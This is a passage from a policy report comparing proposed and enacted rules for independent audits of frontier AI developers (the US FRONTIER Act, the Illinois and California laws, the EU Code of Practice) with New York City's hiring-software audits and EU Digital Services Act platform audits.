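An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. An IVO would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a terrible attack. Experts who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

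The IVO would work continuously and report at least every six months, sending each report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to issue a new report within seven days. These rules would help keep audits from going out of date, which is one of the main weaknesses of a yearly check.

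The government could also order an extra assessment, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings. Officials could request the unredacted report and supporting materials, so they wouldn't depend on the developer's version.

The bill doesn't directly require developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations, though later regulations could. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, and anyone who violated the order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

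### How an IVO would get and lose its licence

The bill would let each applicant for an IVO licence propose its own tests. The applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, its procedure for recommending corrections, and the qualifications of its staff. The plan would also have to explain how the methods would keep up with changes in AI. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

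This would let methods improve without a new law each time, but it could also produce competing standards. One IVO might allow five attempts at each question and switch off the safeguards, while another makes one attempt with them on. The developer would choose and pay its IVO, so it might prefer the second. The Under Secretary's approval is the main protection against this, but it would work only if the department had staff who could tell a good biological test from a bad one.

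The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if:

- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- it was no longer independent of the industry
- models that it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make
- changes in technology had made its methods obsolete
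- it had failed to meet its other duties under the law

Tests can quickly become obsolete, as SWE-bench Verified did. The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to keep checking its own tests. But if only two or three IVOs could assess the largest developers, the government might hesitate to close one. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

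The licence would be especially important because lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. They would be immune from almost all claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The exception would be claims over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, but an IVO that had followed the law and the department's rules would be immune even then. Immunity would make it easier to recruit small firms but would also give them less reason to be careful.

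If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audit might never happen. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party auditing. It is unclear whether obligations in a law that a state had already passed would count as "new". Separately, the Illinois Act lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state agency has designated equivalent, as long as that law also requires independent audits.

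### California's rules for auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. Neither of the two laws signed there in September 2026 requires developers to have an audit, although a CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, could give the impression that they do.

One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the enacted text. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, as under the federal bill. The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must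 also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

A developer might still hire an IVO because, in a lawsuit over harm from its model, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence. The bill first offered a stronger incentive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version that would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, since nobody yet knows how reliable these certificates would be.

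The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before they offer or carry out AI audits that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law, an auditor must tell the agency which standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

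AB 1405 fills several gaps in the Illinois rules. An auditor can't evaluate work that it did for the same client, and its staff can't look for a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who had a major role at the client company in what is being audited must wait 12 months before joining an audit of it. The report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of these.

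Legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the law. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, they can accept one the day after the audit ends, so the hope of a well-paid job could still influence their findings.

### The proposed ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would go much further. According to her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026), the bill would strengthen SB 53 with risk assessments before both internal use and release, evaluators inside the companies, and new state powers. The evaluators would work at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

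The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. But evaluators could still grow too close to the staff around them. Their independence would depend largely on who paid them, how long they stayed and what they could publish.

The bill would also let the state suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A related bill, SB 27, would require developers to report each month how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers, with independent verification of the figures. Both bills are at an early stage and could change substantially. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years.

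### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

European rules focus more on testing the model. The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model is capable of posing them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

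The Code's chapter on safety and security commits signatories to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves. This applies to each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, with two exceptions:

1. The model is similarly safe or safer, with regard to that risk, than a reference model that meets the Code's conditions.
2. The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

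The first exception saves scarce experts from repeating similar tests, but it relies on the developer's own comparison of the models. If the developer uses a weak test, a more dangerous model could appear no worse than the old one. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, though a company could qualify for it more easily by offering them poor terms. The Code requires a company that used no external evaluator to justify this in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

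External evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. The company must give them enough access, time and resources. For many evaluations, this would include access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their questions and the model's answers, which reduces the risk that private questions will end up in the next model's training data.

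The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may do so if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for refusing this access, among other offences, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

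### The legal regimes compared

| Regime | Status | Who needs the check | Who chooses the checker | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Law; from 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developer | Did the developer follow Section 10 and its framework? |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Bill | Large frontier developers | Developer | Did the developer follow its framework? |
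| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Bill | Very large frontier developers | Developer, from a licensed group | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 | Nobody | Whoever wants an audit | Depends on the audit |
| ASSURE Act | Bill | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research | State | Does the developer manage catastrophic risk properly? |
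| EU external evaluation | Voluntary code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with two exceptions | Developer | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? |
| EU AI Office evaluation | Law; enforceable since August 2026 | Any provider the Office decides to investigate | AI Office | Is the provider complying, or does the model pose a systemic risk? |

### What each could conclude about the 83%

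If all these rules were in force and the developer of the laboratory test was large enough to be covered by them, an Illinois auditor could demand the dated plan, the logs and the emails about reducing the number of attempts from five to one. The auditor's conclusion would depend mostly on the wording of the framework.

If the developer's only promise in the framework was to add stronger safeguards to any model that scored 90% on the laboratory test, it kept that promise. If it also promised five attempts per question, the auditor could report a material deviation, and the attorney general could sue. In either case, the auditor could criticise internal controls that let someone reduce the number of attempts to meet a release date. The auditor would also have to consider whether omitting the five refusals and two cut-off answers made the public summary misleading. But the auditor wouldn't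 have to decide whether 90% was a sensible threshold or find out what the model could really do.

An IVO under the federal bill could question the threshold itself. It could interview the biologists and the manager who cut the number of attempts, and run its own approved test on the model with the safeguards off. If the model scored 94% with five attempts per question, the IVO could conclude that the framework was inadequate even though the developer had followed it fully, and recommend a lower threshold or a better test. It could also decide that the model's benefits outweighed the risk.

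An EU external evaluator would deal less with the company's paperwork. The evaluator could ask for a version without safeguards and enough time to test it properly, then report that the model scored 94% without safeguards and 83% with them. These results would be much better evidence about the model than the Illinois auditor needs to collect. But the evaluator might never learn that the developer had broken its own plan. The developer, not the evaluator, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that decision.

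The procurement officer could read redacted versions of the Illinois audit and the IVO's report on the developer's website. The European findings would be harder to get. The Code requires the developer to send any available external reports to the AI Office, but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Unless the evaluator had published its own report, the officer would have to ask the developer for a copy before signing the contract.

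## Comparing disclosure with mandatory audits

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet whether the procurement officer will learn more from them than from a published summary. Two other laws already have a record of audits. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

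### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year they must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates about the software. The auditor's main task is to calculate a statistic called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

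If the software advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and contacted the employers to see whether the students had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates in total. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

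The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other considerations. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Some employers, such as PwC in its *Independent bias audit* (2026), publish their results but reserve the right to argue that the law doesn't cover their tools.

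Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The software may have treated groups similarly, but employers may also have withheld bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it. Employers had a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

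Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is a share of audits, each of which can contain dozens of ratios, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386. Those nine could have come from as many as nine of that study's 13 distinct reports.

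Most of the audits (83%) also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 40 had advanced instead, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues used this method to find the lowest possible value of each published ratio, and 70% of these values were below 0.8. This relies on an extreme assumption, and when they instead assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%.

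The metric would have serious limits even with complete data. For software that scores candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 are men, women's ratio for interviews is 0.25. Software that chose people at random would also get ratios close to 1, even though it would be useless for hiring. In some of the audits that used test data, the applicants' scores were random numbers.

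### How the city enforced its law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' posted audits, where the responsible city department had found only one. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of these never reached the department.

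Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their company, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. They add that the 32 companies the city checked came from published lists of employers that had posted audits. The check therefore couldn't find an employer that had failed to post a required audit.

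*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations, but it was unlikely to find such evidence while relying on a faulty complaint line.

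### The first rounds of DSA audits

The DSA audits cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, so a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt. Of the 25 services that had to be audited in the second round, 23 had published a report by December 2025. Around 1 December 2026, companies began publishing the third round, and *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* described a searchable library that Scott and Jahangir (2026) had built for the reports.

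These rules are starting to apply to AI companies too. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The audits cover duties such as removing illegal content, protecting children and managing "systemic risks" to society, but not a model's test scores.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares auditors' opinions on individual duties in the first two rounds. KPMG is one of those auditors.

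| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The auditors' overall opinions were much harsher. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion. Failing a few duties is apparently enough to get one.

The fall in negative opinions on individual duties may mean platforms improved. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, quotes a Commission official who considered the first round largely a success and said many companies were already correcting themselves. But four services were new to the second round, one company had replaced its most critical auditor, and the percentages appear to leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion.

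### Vague duties and differing opinions

The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what such words mean before judging compliance. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definition where one existed. Facebook's threshold for "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

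An auditor who accepts the company's definition can only check whether the company followed its own rule, however lenient that rule is. Facebook offered users recommendations that weren't based on profiling, as required, but campaigners complained that the setting didn't stay on. EY's report doesn't mention this. The audits did at least make Facebook's definitions public, so outsiders can now dispute them.

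Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors handled the same duties at four platforms in the first round:

| Platform and auditor | Can users change what the platform recommends? | Does the platform know who is under 18? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but gave no size for the effect | Reported "reasonable accuracy", with no method or error rate |
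| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Accepted the age that users state |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence about the whole period | Gave no opinion on protecting minors, because the Commission was investigating |

Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative audit conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of the evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting figures. They read only the public versions of four reports by two firms, so they can't establish that candour caused the worse results. Even so, an auditor who sees this pattern has a reason not to disclose weak evidence.

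Auditors also disagreed about what to do when the Commission was already investigating a platform. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason, arguing that the Commission might have evidence EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps. An auditor can still report what it found and add that officials may know more.

FTI Consulting did roughly that when it audited X, formerly Twitter. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only FTI gave negative opinions on how systemic risks were managed. X had told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never provided the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry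 group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases, and it did so for X.

In the second round, X had no negative opinions on individual duties. KPMG reports that X still got a negative overall opinion because of the many open investigations, while Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think auditors had found X worse.

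The audits were more useful where the duty was specific. When someone reports content as illegal, the platform must promptly tell that person what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of audit reports gave a negative opinion on this duty, but none did on the rules for recommendation systems. Platforms may comply better with the rules on recommendations, but Holznagel offers another explanation, noting that in the first round EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of platforms' algorithms.

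### Disclosure and audits on the same six questions

| Question | Disclosure without a required audit | Required audits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does information appear? | Mostly what a law names or what helps sales | Nearly always in the EU, rarely in New York |
| Is it true? | Nobody outside the company has to check | An outsider checks, but often only documents and procedures |
| Can readers compare results? | Rarely, because companies choose their own tests | Partly, because auditors use different data or interpret duties differently |
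| Does conduct change? | Publicity has led to some further disclosure | Unknown in New York; possibly in the EU |
| What does it cost? | Staff time and legal risk | The same, plus the auditor, at an estimated $300,000 or more for a limited frontier AI audit |
| How fast can the rules adapt? | Quickly, if the law leaves methods open | Quickly if officials can update the criteria, slowly if the rules fix a metric |

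Whether information is published seems to depend more on who decides which companies the law covers than on the choice between disclosure and audits. The Commission names the platforms, while New York employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Illinois falls between the two, with fixed thresholds for computing power and revenue.

X's inability to produce the document is the best evidence that audits can improve accuracy. FTI could ask for it, but readers of X's published risk report could not. Auditors who only confirm that a policy exists are unlikely to make a similar discovery.

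People also have to find audit results before they can compare them. New York has no central collection of audits, and some employers posted each new report at the same web address, erasing the previous results. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting less than two years' worth of audits. They recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator in a machine-readable format, and that the regulator publish them all in one place. The same steps would help equally with disclosure laws.

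The evidence on conduct is the weakest. Nobody knows how many New York employers use software covered by the law, so researchers can't tell whether discrimination has fallen. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. That might have helped applicants, or it might have returned the decision to people who were just as biased. The experiment in Gujarat remains the best evidence that audits can change conduct, but it compared carefully designed audits with poor ones and had no group of plants that only had to disclose their pollution.

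Audit rules can adapt faster than critics often assume. Without any amendment to the EU's Digital Services Act, the second round of audits under it covered a code of conduct on hate speech that was outside the scope of the first, and new guidelines on protecting minors gave auditors more to check against.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that audits can make immature measurements look reliable. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. In New York, one vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. A careless law could similarly allow the 83% in the laboratory test to be called "independently audited" without making the measurement any more reliable.

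Defenders reply that auditors can grade their confidence and report its limits, which is the purpose of the four AI Assurance Levels. The auditor of the laboratory test could confirm the count but report finding no evidence that the questions predict how much a novice would gain. This reply is convincing only if candid auditors don't make their clients look worse than evasive ones do. A law could help by requiring every auditor to report the same list of limits and to distinguish "we found a violation" from "we couldn't tell".

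Another objection is that audits become box-ticking. Albert found that first-round DSA auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks. Platforms must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but didn't say whether the platform should already have assessed a particular feature.

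Defenders of mandatory audits propose back-checks and public findings. The Comptroller's review was in effect a back-check on the city, and it found 17 problems where the city had found one, which suggests how much a superficial review can miss. Publishing findings is less effective by itself. X could still reject FTI's public findings and change auditors. Regulators could at least require a company that drops a critical auditor to explain why, and require the new auditor to follow up on every open finding.

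Companies also object that audits are burdensome and could expose sensitive information. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in a federal draft could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Size thresholds address much of the complaint about burden, because most AI companies would need no audit under either Illinois law or the federal proposals. On trade secrets, the European think tank interface argues that outsiders can evaluate systems in a safe environment that protects commercially sensitive details. Auditors can read documents on the company's premises or run tests inside sealed hardware.

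Secure access doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over unfavourable results it must publish, which is probably why some New York employers didn't publish their audits. A legislature could shield companies that publish a problem and fix it quickly, but this would make it harder for people already harmed to win compensation. Requiring auditors to send every report directly to the regulator seems better, because a company could no longer hide a bad result by failing to post it as required.

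### Positions on the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that NetChoice criticised. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, supported the draft's use of IVOs but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections. The consumer group Public Citizen warned that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them, and New York City's experience supports that warning.

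Much of the opposition had little to do with audits. More than 200 state legislators objected to the draft's limits on state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act narrowed those limits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

In September 2026, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, it was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support weakens the claim that leading developers would find such audits unworkable, but doesn't commit OpenAI to the whole bill. Large developers may also welcome a single federal standard in place of different state ones.

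King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it would create competing licensed verifiers. The idea draws on a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which governments set the goals and private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. King argues that this would attract experts from AI companies, insurance and safety institutes, and let methods improve without new laws. He expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive.

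A developer might equally avoid a verifier that is fast, competent and strict. X's change of auditor shows how easily a company can replace a critic, though it doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient one. King relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent poor work. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes a similar case by pointing to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, but that collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors. If the regulator assigned verifiers to developers, a developer couldn't choose the most lenient one, and verifiers could still compete to develop better methods.

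King would also apply the IVO assessment to developers that exceed either the bill's revenue limit or its spending limit, instead of only those that exceed both. The bill lets officials raise the threshold for computing power but not lower it, even though better methods could allow developers to train a dangerous model with less computing power. He suggests letting officials lower the threshold too and adding benchmark scores as another trigger. Developers might then have a reason to score badly on those benchmarks, so officials would need to check for weak elicitation.

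### How to judge a proposed rule

Anyone reading a bill that requires audits can work through six questions:

1. **What exactly is audited?** Try to write the sentence that the auditor would sign. "The reported score is correct", "the developer followed its framework" and "the safeguards are adequate" require very different work. If the bill doesn't make clear which one it means, companies will probably choose the easiest.
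2. **Against which criteria?** Find out who writes them and whether two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. A good test is to ask whether leaving five refusals out of a public summary would count as a violation.
3. **By whom?** Look for the skills an auditor needs, the ties to the developer that would disqualify it, and who can remove a bad auditor. Check as well who decides that a company needs an audit at all.
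4. **Paid by whom?** The right to choose and dismiss the auditor matters as much as the fee. See whether a company can replace its auditor after a bad report without explaining why.
5. **With what access?** The auditor should be able to see things the company didn't offer, such as logs of abandoned runs, and to interview staff. There should also be a quick way to settle disputes over access.
6. **What follows a bad finding?** Someone with the power to act should receive the full report and have a deadline for responding. Compare the penalty with what the company would save by ignoring the finding.

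Suppose a bill said only, "Every large developer shall obtain an annual independent audit of its safety tests and publish a summary." The developer of the laboratory test could comply by hiring a friendly firm to recount the 83 correct answers from the saved grades. The firm wouldn't need to see the dated plan or speak to the biologists, and the developer could publish a summary saying the audit had confirmed its score. If the firm did find a problem, nobody would have to act on it.

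A better bill would require the auditor to compare the test with the dated plan, regrade a random sample of answers, and rerun the questions with the safeguards off. The regulator would assign a licensed auditor and pay it from a fund that all large developers contribute to. The auditor would send its full report to the regulator and the developer on the same day, and the developer would have 30 days to correct each problem or explain why it disagreed. A second team would repeat part of the audit.

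An audit like this would probably cost closer to $1 million than $300,000, because the auditor would need access to internal records and a version of the model without safeguards. The procurement officer would learn that the developer had planned five attempts at each question but made only one. The officer would also learn what the model scored when the auditor made all five.
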